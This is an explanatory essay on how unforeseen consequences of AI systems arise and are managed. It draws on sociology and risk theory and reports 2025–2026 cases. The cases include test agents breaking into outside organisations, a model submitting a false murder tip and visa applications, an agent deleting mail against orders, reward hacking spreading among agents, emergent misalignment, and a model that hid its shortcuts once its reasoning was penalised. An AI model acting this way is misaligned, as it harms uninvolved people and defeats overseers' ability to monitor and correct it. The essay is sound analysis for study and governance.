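# Managing unforeseen consequences of AI systems, especially harms to people

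## What counts as an unforeseen consequence

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model that Anthropic was testing, submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form, which nobody had asked it to do. The model was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one of those pages had a tip form. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), the website's records listed the message as spam and it never reached the police, who didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October.

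An unforeseen consequence is an effect that decision-makers did not expect when they acted. With AI, the decision-makers are the developers who train a model, the companies that build it into products, the users who give it work and the officials who permit these activities. The people harmed are often not among them. Managing unforeseen consequences means dealing with effects that nobody can fully list, by searching for harms before release, limiting what a system can reach, monitoring it in use and settling who pays for any harm afterwards. Most of the vocabulary comes from sociology, economics and safety engineering, and people use it so loosely that it causes confusion about who is at fault and what would help.

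### Unintended and unanticipated

The sociologist Robert K. Merton was the first to study unforeseen consequences systematically, in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). He considered only actions that people have motives for and choose from among alternatives, and asked why these so often have results that the actor did not expect. The first causes he listed were ignorance and error. He also warned against equating "unforeseen" with "bad". Many drugs, for example, have turned out to have useful side effects.

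Merton's restriction to purposive action means that applying his definition to AI requires deciding whose action it is. For managing consequences, the action that counts is people's decision to run a model on live web pages. Whatever the model then does is one of the consequences of that decision, even if a model that fills in a form can look like the actor. This approach works whether or not a model has purposes of its own.

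In his 2015 article *Unintended but not unanticipated consequences*, Frank de Zwart pointed out that later social scientists had replaced Merton's word "unanticipated" with "unintended" and treated the two as synonyms. But an unintended consequence is any effect that was not the purpose of the action, whether or not anyone expected it. Treating the words as synonyms hides the effects that nobody aimed at but somebody fully expected. For example, a government builds irrigation canals to bring water to farmers, and the canals spread schistosomiasis, a disease that people catch from infested water. Early builders may not have known this would happen, but a ministry that builds the same canals today does know. The disease is unintended in both cases but unforeseen only in the first.

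AI agents, which take actions by themselves, such as using websites or running programs, already provide a case of the second sort. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports an October 2026 finding by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon that agents went beyond what their users had authorised in 19.2 per cent of test runs. No company wants its agent to do that, but a company that has read the figure and ships an agent anyway cannot call the next overstep unforeseen unless it can show that its agent oversteps much less often than the ones in the study.

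Whether a harm was foreseen decides what the responsible person has to answer for. Someone who expected the harm and went ahead accepted it in exchange for a benefit, usually at other people's expense. They have to answer for whether the benefit was worth it, whether the people at risk knew, and whether they could easily have reduced the risk. If they did not expect the harm, they have to show that they looked hard enough for it. A firm that calls a known side effect an "unintended consequence" is therefore being generous to itself, because the phrase attracts some of the sympathy that people have for honest surprise.

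The remedies also differ. Redesigning a product, warning people, compensating them and abandoning the product all require someone to identify the effect first. Until then, the only available precautions are general ones: exposing few people at first, keeping actions reversible, monitoring closely and continuing to look for unforeseen effects.

### Unforeseen and unforeseeable

An effect is "unforeseen" if the people who made the decision did not expect it. Calling it "unforeseeable" is the much stronger claim that nobody in their position could have expected it, however hard they looked. Courts mostly ask whether a careful person in that position should have expected the effect, a standard between the two.

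In 1996 the internet provider AOL introduced a profanity filter that stopped residents of Scunthorpe, a town in the north of England, from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. AOL evidently did not foresee this, though a resident who read the rule in advance probably would have. Within a few years the mistake was well known among programmers as the Scunthorpe problem, so anyone who builds such a filter now has no excuse for repeating it. Whether a consequence counts as unforeseen therefore depends on whose knowledge is considered, and at what time.

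AI development spreads this kind of knowledge among many people. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how this happens. A developer who offers a pre-trained model often doesn't know how other firms will adapt and use it. A firm that uses the model for a particular purpose may not recognise that this use carries different risks from the ones the developer had in mind. The communities at risk are not always users of the system, so the people best able to foresee a harm may have no contact with anyone who could prevent it.

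When a risk is measured also matters. NIST notes that measuring a risk early in a system's life can give a different result from measuring it later, and that laboratory measurements can differ from what emerges in ordinary use. According to SmarterArticles, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had run an agent called OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. In February 2026 she pointed it at her real inbox, which was much bigger, and told it to take no action until she said so, but it started deleting her email. The instruction appears to have dropped out while the agent was compressing the mail to fit its working memory. Weeks of good behaviour had made the deletion hard to expect, but a trial on an inbox of realistic size might well have exposed the problem.

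Any harm can count as foreseeable or unforeseeable, depending on how specifically it is described. Before July 2026, many people could have predicted that an AI agent acting on the web would do something unwelcome, but probably far fewer would have predicted that it would invent an eyewitness sighting in a homicide case. The description should be only as specific as needed to identify a precaution that would have worked. Anthropic needed to foresee only that forms on real websites have real recipients, not that its model would send a false homicide tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) lists what Anthropic had prohibited the model from doing: logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases, and submitting anything destructive. The list did not cover form submissions in general.

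### Risk, uncertainty and the missing entry

NIST defines risk as a composite of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. For a list of n possible events, with p standing for the probability of each and c for its cost, the usual way to combine them is to multiply and add:

expected loss = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

An estimate of expected loss leaves out any harm that nobody thought to list, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal the omission. Suppose, with invented figures, that an office wants an agent to handle its errands and lists two things that could go wrong on any errand: an unwanted purchase (probability 0.015, cost $200) and a deleted file (probability 0.005, cost $1,000). The expected loss is $3 plus $5, or $8 an errand. Suppose each errand also carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false report to the police, which would cost $50,000 to put right, and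 nobody in the office has thought of it. That adds $50, so the expected loss is $58 an errand, about seven times the office's estimate.

Leaving an event off the list has the same effect on the sum as giving it a probability of zero. NIST warns that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low, but anyone who applies the formula to an incomplete list unknowingly treats every omitted risk as zero. More careful work on the purchase and the deleted file would not have helped the office.

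The classic distinction between risk and uncertainty comes from the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure, either by calculation, as with dice, or by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. In his example, a champagne producer whose bottles burst at a steady rate can treat the breakages as an ordinary business cost. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unlike any others to be grouped with past cases, and he thought that nobody could insure against it in the same way. NIST uses "risk" more broadly than Knight did, for any event with a probability and a consequence, however unreliable the probability estimate.

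Not everyone accepts Knight's distinction. In the tradition of Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, a person's probability for an event is the odds at which they would bet on it, so they can always assign one, even to an event that has never happened before. This seems a fair reply for events that somebody has thought of. A security team can put odds on an agent leaking a password without a long statistical record, and will usually decide better for having done so. But nobody can put odds on an event they have never thought of. "Uncertainty" in Knight's broad sense therefore includes both known possibilities with no trustworthy probability and possibilities that nobody has thought of.

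### Known and unknown, four ways

Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, made a version of this division famous at a press briefing in 2002, when he spoke of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. He left out the fourth combination, unknown knowns, which are facts that somebody knows but decision-makers ignore or never hear.

One possible AI case is described in a letter about chatbots that a US senator sent to Anthropic (Cassidy, 2025). The letter cites an August 2025 Reuters investigation, which found that Meta's rules for its AI had let bots hold "sensual" chats with children. Somebody at Meta wrote those rules and so knew they allowed such chats, but parents deciding whether to let a child talk to the bots presumably did not know.

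| | Somebody has the facts | Nobody has the facts yet |
|---|---|---|
| **The people deciding have it in mind** | *Known known.* Agents exceed their users' authority, at a rate of 19.2 per cent in the tests that SmarterArticles describes. | *Known unknown.* A developer knows that other firms will adapt its model, and cannot tell for what uses or with what risks. |
| **The people deciding do not have it in mind** | *Unknown known.* Meta's rules let bots hold "sensual" chats with children, and parents decide without knowing it. | *Unknown unknown.* An agent invents a murder tip and sends it through a form that its instructions did not cover. |

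The right cell for a case depends on whose knowledge is in question. For any manager at Meta who had read the rules and let them stand, the chats were a known known, and "unforeseen" is the wrong word for them. The last cell is also hard to assign with confidence, because it is nearly impossible to prove that nobody had thought of a possibility. Anthropic's list of prohibitions did not include form submissions, but that does not prove that nobody there had considered them. If an engineer had worried about forms and kept quiet, or spoken up and got no answer, the murder tip belongs one cell to the left. A milder version of this may be common, in which the kind of behaviour is already on record and only its severity is new. Anthropic found two faults in a set of earlier cybersecurity incidents: a tendency to disregard evidence that the model was on the real internet, and a willingness to do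 harm in narrow pursuit of a task. It had already described weaker forms of both in the system cards it publishes with its models.

Consequences can also move from one category to another. Since October 2026, people who test agents on live websites have known that an agent might invent a form submission, but they have no reliable rate for it, so it is a known unknown. Counting how often it happens would make it a known known. An unknown known should be the easiest to move, because somebody has already found it out, but decision-makers have to listen to engineers, users and strangers whom they may have reasons to ignore.

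### Hazard, incident and harm

Most official definitions distinguish, roughly, between a hazard, which is a condition that could lead to harm, and harm itself, which is the actual injury or loss. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) proposed definitions for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, after a survey of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. They define an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to any of these harms: injury to people's health, including mental health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly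 lead to any of these harms.

Under the OECD's definitions, near misses are hazards. Many people use "incident" more broadly, to include events in which an AI system almost caused harm. The broader sense is better for learning from surprises, because a near miss can teach people much the same about what can go wrong without anyone being harmed. The Philadelphia tip, which a spam label stopped, is an incident in the broader sense but arguably only a hazard in the OECD's.

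Neither definition refers to what anybody intended or expected. Perset and Aranda explicitly include deliberate misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose. A register of incidents will therefore mix unforeseen harms with harms that somebody predicted, accepted or even wanted, so its length doesn't measure how often people fail to foresee harm.

Harm can fall on individuals, groups or society, and it can go unnoticed at each level for different reasons. Yue's deleted mail harmed an individual, and it came to light at once because she was watching. The people AOL turned away were a group in the OECD's sense, which covers people who live in the same place or share a characteristic. A single rejected applicant sees only a broken sign-up page, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares addresses. The obvious example of harm to society is an election distorted by AI-made falsehoods,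 where there may be no single person who can show an injury. Officials do not agree on how to classify this kind of harm. Perset and Aranda place harm to democratic processes under critical infrastructure in countries that class elections that way, and under harm to communities elsewhere.

The size and kind of harm also affect what people notice. OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a short companion to the definitions, distinguishes harms that are easy to count, such as financial loss, from psychological and reputational harms that are not. It also considers whether a harm can recur and whether anyone can reverse it. Small harms can add up, which is why the OECD wording allows for a "series of events". One false tip in a spam folder does a police department almost no harm. If thousands of agents sent them, detectives might reasonably stop reading the form, and this would harm families who have never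 used an AI system.

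## Why AI systems surprise the people who build and use them

### Merton's five causes

Merton's 1936 article listed five causes of unforeseen consequences, and there are examples of each in AI. The first is ignorance, which he thought was often reasonable because finding out takes time and money, and people have to act before they know everything. For example, a developer who sends a model to randomly selected web pages cannot read them all beforehand. The second is error, which often comes from habit, when somebody assumes that what worked before will work again. Summer Yue did this when she moved her agent from a test inbox to her real one.

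Merton used the phrase "imperious immediacy of interest" to mean wanting one result so much that one ignores the action's other effects. A probable example is the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Basic values can have a similar effect, because people who think an action is right in itself may not ask what will follow from it. A developer committed to open software may publish a model for anyone to download, and be unable to take it back when teenagers use it to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. Finally, a prediction can change the behaviour it describes. Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this with drug-crime records from Oakland, California, in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). A program that predicts crime from police records sends officers back to districts they already patrol heavily, where they record more crime, and the new records seem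 to confirm the prediction.

Ignorance probably accounts for more surprises in AI than the other four causes do, even though the companies built the products themselves.

### Learned behaviour

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so they can usually trace what it does to a specific instruction. Developers instead train a language model on examples, using a program that repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to make the wanted output slightly more likely. The examples show what the model should do in similar cases. Its behavior in other cases depends on the same numbers, which nobody can yet interpret reliably, so developers mostly discover that behavior by trying the model.

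*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, is the best-known demonstration of how badly an AI system can surprise the people who build it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model a little further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model about things unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers (roughly, answers hostile to people or plainly harmful) about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those eight questions. On a larger set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6 per cent of the time.

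Two comparisons helped to narrow down the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code stayed well behaved. So did a model fine-tuned on the insecure code after the researchers rewrote the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as bad, but the assistant was no longer deceiving anyone. A plausible explanation is that the original training made the model more like the sort of character who would deceive a user, and such characters have other bad habits too. But this explanation came after Betley and colleagues had found the effect by accident.

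Before publishing, the team tested whether other researchers would have expected the results. They mixed the real results into a long list of possible ones and asked researchers how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the mentions of Hitler. This is better evidence than asking people afterwards, when many will remember half expecting the results. However, the survey measured surprise, and some of the respondents might have predicted the results if they had spent a week thinking about that one experiment.

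Later experiments have found the same effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the comparison between secure and insecure code in four families of models, and alignment scores fell in all four after training on insecure code. Training on examples other than code can also produce the effect. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on narrow sets of medical, financial or sports examples, then gave each model 168 prompts on other subjects, eight times each. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time, respectively.

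Removing everything malicious from the training data may not be enough to prevent this. *Position* (2026), a paper on the need for stronger evidence in this field, reports experiments with two sets of harmless training examples, one about aesthetic preferences and one about scatological ones. After training on the aesthetic set, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88 per cent) were misaligned. After training on the scatological set, 47 of 1,039 were (4.52 per cent). An earlier team had measured 4.01 per cent after training on deliberately misaligned code. Another AI model graded the answers, so grading errors may account for part of these low rates.

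Inspecting training data can also completely fail to reveal a problem. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned, although a person checking its training data would have seen only harmless-looking numbers.

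### Agents on live systems

An AI agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually does no harm until a person acts on it. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had left a cybersecurity test, reached the open internet and broken into outside computers over five days. The agent's target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and according to The Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company*, it was apparently looking for the answers to the test.

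Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations during similar tests. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that the earliest incident dated from April and that two of the organisations had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. An outside contractor had built all four exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of what Anthropic called a "misunderstanding" with the contractor.

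The tests affected people who had no connection to them. In one incident, Anthropic says, the model mistook a real company for the fictional target of the same name, downloaded data on the company's users in bulk and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 affected 15 outside systems and got into a security firm's database.

Anthropic also misread the incidents at first. In July it called them closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that the internet they could see was simulated. It had changed its mind by September, after its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, each time making it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model became more ready to admit that it might do harm, but it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. The researchers concluded that its reasoning had favoured whatever let it continue. In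 a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models behaved similarly about 30 per cent of the time.

Not every surprise comes from a wrong setting. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately left internet access on when it tested Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

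News broke in October that one of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 applications for US visas through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. According to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), Anthropic discovered this and other incidents in late September, and the government responded by telling AI companies that they must disclose such incidents. The false homicide tip came out at the same time. The model had written that it recalled someone "matching the description", but Bot Mutiny points out that the website gave no description of the perpetrator.

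| What happened | Who was affected | How long it went unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January | Organisations that Anthropic has not named | About seven months |
| Three other Claude models did the same, from April onwards | Three organisations | About three months for the earliest |
| OpenAI's agent broke into outside computers over five days | Hugging Face and others | An OpenAI team saw early signs in late May; the company disclosed the break-in on 21 July |
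| A Claude model submitted 20 visa applications in May and August | The State Department | About four months for the first |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false homicide tip on 18 July | Philadelphia police | The police learned of it 81 days later |

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the October cases as minimal. The police took the false tip more seriously. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that they also criticised the company for taking two months to report the tip. Anthropic is right about the outcome, but a spam label, rather than any action by Anthropic, stopped the tip.

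Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", meaning that when a restriction keeps a model from completing a task, the model works around it instead of stopping. This helps explain the surprises, because customers pay for agents that keep trying when something gets in the way, and an agent may not distinguish well between an obstacle and a prohibition.

### Systems that interact

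In each of Anthropic's four break-ins, a single model was working alone. Other surprises come from combinations of parts that seem safe separately. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied these in *Normal Accidents* (1984) and argued that some systems will have serious accidents however good their parts and operators are. Two properties make a system prone to such accidents. The first is complexity, by which he means that parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. The second is tight coupling, which means that steps follow one another so fast, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in.

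A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its mistakes rarely hurt anyone. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers can follow what is going wrong. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open while a control-room light suggested that it had closed. The operators were misled about how much water the reactor held, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Both faults were ordinary, and the danger came from their combination.

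Critics object that Perrow gave no good way to measure complexity or tight coupling, so an analyst can always call a system complex once it has failed. Others point to aircraft carriers, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few disasters, partly because the crews train constantly and even junior sailors can halt a landing. Perrow's theory is probably more useful for deciding where to look for problems than for predicting accidents.

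Groups of AI agents are a natural place to look for surprises because they pass work to one another at machine speed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, that tested whether cheating spreads among them. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests that checked their code was faulty, so correct code failed it. They could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or they could cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

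Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of what each had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Ninety-four per cent of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. A company that tested its agents one at a time would have seen the 7 per cent rate and might have thought it tolerable.

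Rare cheating by individuals does not protect a large team. If each of n agents cheats independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of them cheats is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each agent has a 7 per cent chance of cheating, a team of 16 has a 69 per cent chance of at least one cheat. In Vaid's largest teams, which had 256 agents, a much smaller proportion cheated when the record was empty (2 of 159). Even at that rate, a full team has about a 96 per cent chance of at least one cheat. If the automatic check accepts the first cheat, most agents that see it will probably cheat too.

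The team instructions accurately stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Hardly anyone would have worried about this sentence, but it led to some of the cheating. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did.

Catching the cheats only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated anyway, probably because honest code always failed the faulty test and even a rejected cheat showed them something that worked. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating more, much as Perrow's critics would expect. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. Only 12 cheated after one warning about the faulty test, and 2 after two warnings. But once the check had accepted a cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated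 even after a warning.

The results are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. How far cheating spread also depended on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the networks of 256 agents, a planted cheat spread to 30 per cent of agents within a few rounds, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

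### Safety measures that backfire

Perrow also warned that safety devices add parts to a system and so give it new ways to fail. Many current AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check what the model is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes such a failure at Google. During a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

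Training makes a model less likely to produce whatever brings a penalty. If the penalty falls on a written mention of a shortcut, the model can avoid it by giving up the shortcut or by using the shortcut without mentioning it, and the second option lets it keep the reward from the shortcut. Anyone who watched only the 61 per cent fall would have thought the model was improving. Google now cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

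Attempts to cure emergent misalignment can go wrong in a similar way. An obvious remedy is to mix the insecure code with examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested this on several models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The models appeared aligned on the standard questions, even when much of the mixture was insecure code. But adding an opening instruction about coding brought the misaligned answers back, and they were more frequent when insecure code made up a larger share of the mixture. A developer who relied on the standard questions would have released the model believing the remedy had worked, and the programmers who used it would have been the first to discover the misalignment.

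### The objection that somebody predicted it

Many people in the field would say that little of this was surprising. Chan quotes Kok Tin Gan, who runs a cybersecurity firm, as saying that if we give an AI a goal and let it decide how to achieve it, "we should not be surprised" when it does things we never intended. Gan has a good case, because *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described both harmful side effects and reward hacking in 2016. Its first author, Dario Amodei, is now the chief executive of Anthropic.

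The break-ins fit the objection well. Anthropic admits that its testing did not anticipate them, but it also says that they were not a new kind of failure and would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet. Someone could have taken that precaution without predicting how Mythos 5 would reason, just by suspecting that a contractor might get a setting wrong and checking. The problem at OpenAI was an unknown known. In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) points out that, by OpenAI's own account, an internal team observed the models' unauthorised communication in late May but nobody escalated it.

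The visa applications are harder to excuse than the break-ins because 19 of the 20 date from August, after Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had acted on real systems during tests. The lesson that a model in a test may act on the real world applied beyond hacking, although a reader could have missed the connection with filling in forms because the announcement was about hacking exercises.

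Google's episode was also predictable. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues had published an experiment in which penalizing a model based on its written reasoning taught it to hide its intention to cheat. At Google, the penalty reached the reasoning by accident, which is error in Merton's sense rather than ignorance. Vaid predicted part of his own result from psychology experiments in which people break a rule more readily after seeing others break it with approval. Other researchers had already reported that reward hacking can spread between agents.

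Emergent misalignment is the exception. Surveyed researchers who did not know which results were real rated the real ones as highly surprising. If anyone had predicted that training a model on insecure code would make it call for enslaving humanity, the prediction does not seem to have reached the people most likely to hear it.

The objection is therefore mostly right about these cases, but it is less reassuring than its supporters may think. People have given so many warnings about AI that almost any failure will match one of them afterwards. To show that a company should have foreseen a harm, a critic needs a warning that the company could have picked out beforehand and acted on. There was such a warning for the break-ins, since cutting a hacking exercise off from the internet is an old and easy precaution, but the survey suggests that there was none for emergent misalignment.

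## Deciding before the consequences are known

Anyone who wants to prevent harm from a new technology has to decide how far to restrict it before its effects are clear. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it and customers depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

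One of his examples was the motor car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Their view was reasonable, because dust was the harm people could see at the time. Nobody could have predicted smog and a century of road deaths with enough confidence to justify controls.

People can come to depend on an AI model within months. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, and so many users protested that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. Users' attachment made the model hard to retire, even though OpenAI controlled the computers it ran on and could easily switch it off.

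Rules that name hazards have the same problem, because people can only write a rule about a hazard they have already identified. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted most systems by their intended purpose, such as ranking job applicants. ChatGPT, which has no single purpose, appeared the next year, and legislators had to add separate duties for general-purpose models before they passed the law in 2024. Companies' internal rules have similar gaps. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which left out some of the runs in which models used tools. It widened the monitoring after its agent broke into Hugging Face. A broader rule, such as "do no harm", covers every hazard, but an engineer can't work out from it what to do.

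The dilemma is probably overstated. People often know a good deal about a technology's effects early on, and many of the AI surprises of 2026 matched warnings that somebody could have acted on. People can also change technologies that are already in wide use. Chlorofluorocarbons were in fridges and spray cans all over the world when governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and within about ten years rich countries had almost stopped making them, partly because manufacturers had substitutes. People also have to look for a technology's effects to learn about them, so how much they know at any stage is partly their own choice.

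### Precaution

The precautionary principle has a weak form and a strong form. Governments adopted a weak form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which they may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Under the strong form, anyone who wants to introduce a technology must first produce evidence that it is safe.

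Thalidomide is perhaps the best argument for the strong form. A West German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and it caused malformed limbs and other defects in more than 10,000 children. American law already required a manufacturer to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the US Food and Drug Administration, turned it down in November 1960 because she found the safety evidence poor. Doctors did not connect the drug with birth defects until a year later. Kelsey could keep the drug off the market without foreseeing the birth defects, which makes this kind of rule attractive for dealing with unforeseen harm.

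Restrictions are also easier to undo than many harms, since a regulator can later release a safe product it wrongly held back but may be unable to repair the damage from a dangerous one it permitted. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed formally that when a decision is irreversible and better information is on its way, waiting has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

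Finally, an AI company can gather evidence more easily than the people at risk. The company chooses what to test, pays for the tests and profits from the release, while the people at risk usually have no access to the system until it is already affecting them. It therefore seems fair to ask the company to provide evidence first.

### Trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that modern societies relied far too much on anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them, and too little on resilience, which means coping with dangers as they appear and learning from them. He thought regulators who demand proof of safety before any trial are asking for something impossible, because people mostly learn what is safe by trying things.

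The first half of Collingridge's dilemma supports Wildavsky. If nobody can know the effects of a technology early on, more study before release will mostly produce precautions against the wrong hazards. Money spent on those precautions does nothing about the harm that occurs, while spare hospital beds, skilled engineers and insurance help in almost any emergency. Small failures also expose weaknesses before those weaknesses cause large failures. Jogging slightly raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but makes the runner safer for the rest of the week.

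Adam Thierer applied similar reasoning to digital technology in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should be free to try new things by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that serious harm is likely. Nobody needed a licence to start a website, and the internet's designers had not imagined many of its best uses. A regulator who requires permission in advance can consider a list of possible harms, but can't weigh them against benefits that nobody has foreseen.

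The case for trial and error has two weaknesses. The first is that people learn from errors only if they notice them, and Anthropic's break-ins went unnoticed for months. The second is that trial and error can be unfair, because the company learns from errors that may injure somebody who never agreed to take part.

### The unforeseen costs of precaution

The best-known objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that it gives no guidance because restrictions have risks too. If a government keeps a new medicine off the market, some patients may die without it. If it blocks nuclear power stations, electricity companies may burn more coal. Anyone who applied the principle consistently would have to reject the technology, the restriction and doing nothing. The principle seems to give guidance only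 because people look at some risks and ignore others. They tend to fear whatever is new or easy to picture, so they can overlook the harms of delay, which are often familiar and hard to picture.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic gives a personal example of harm from delay. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Amodei has an obvious commercial interest in what people expect of AI medicine, but the harm he describes is real. It would not appear in any register of AI incidents, and nobody can say which patients would have lived if a tool had come out a year earlier.

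Defenders of precaution usually reply that it should apply only to severe or irreversible harms. Sunstein himself accepts a version of this for catastrophes. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out three conditions for extreme caution to be reasonable. The people deciding must have no reliable probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must be ones that could lead to outcomes they could not accept.

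This reply answers much of Sunstein's objection, but AI doesn't fit Gardiner's conditions neatly. People care a great deal about what they might gain if AI leads to new cures, and a patient's death during a delay is as irreversible as a death caused by a machine. Unforeseen harms add another difficulty, because nobody knows how severe they will be. People may not be able to list everything that could go wrong with an agent, but they can roughly judge the severity by asking how much damage it could do with the accounts, machines and money it controls. An agent that can only read a calendar needs much less caution than one that can run code on the open internet.

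### Decisions that are cheap to reverse

Collingridge himself advises people to assume that some of their decisions will be wrong, and to choose options that make mistakes quick to discover and easy to correct. He wants them to avoid depending on a single technology and to prefer systems that still work tolerably when a forecast fails. He asks more of developers than Thierer does, because they have to make sure before they begin that they can change course later. But he does not demand proof of safety in advance, as a strict precautionary regulator would.

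According to Collingridge's *The Management of Scale* (1992), technologies are hard to change later when they come in large units, take a long time to build, need a great deal of capital and depend on specialised infrastructure. In AI, data centres and the largest training runs have most of these features, but a company can change a model on its own servers in an afternoon.

Staged release is the most familiar way of applying Collingridge's remedy to AI. A developer opens a system to a growing number of users and checks for problems before each step. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, so that people could look for misuse of the smaller versions before the largest came out. The first users can also be a company's own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained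 to work on long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed, and the company paused access. It then wrote new tests, improved the training and monitoring, and gave users more control before restoring limited access. This is a good example of Wildavsky's method in which the company's own staff were the first people exposed to the errors.

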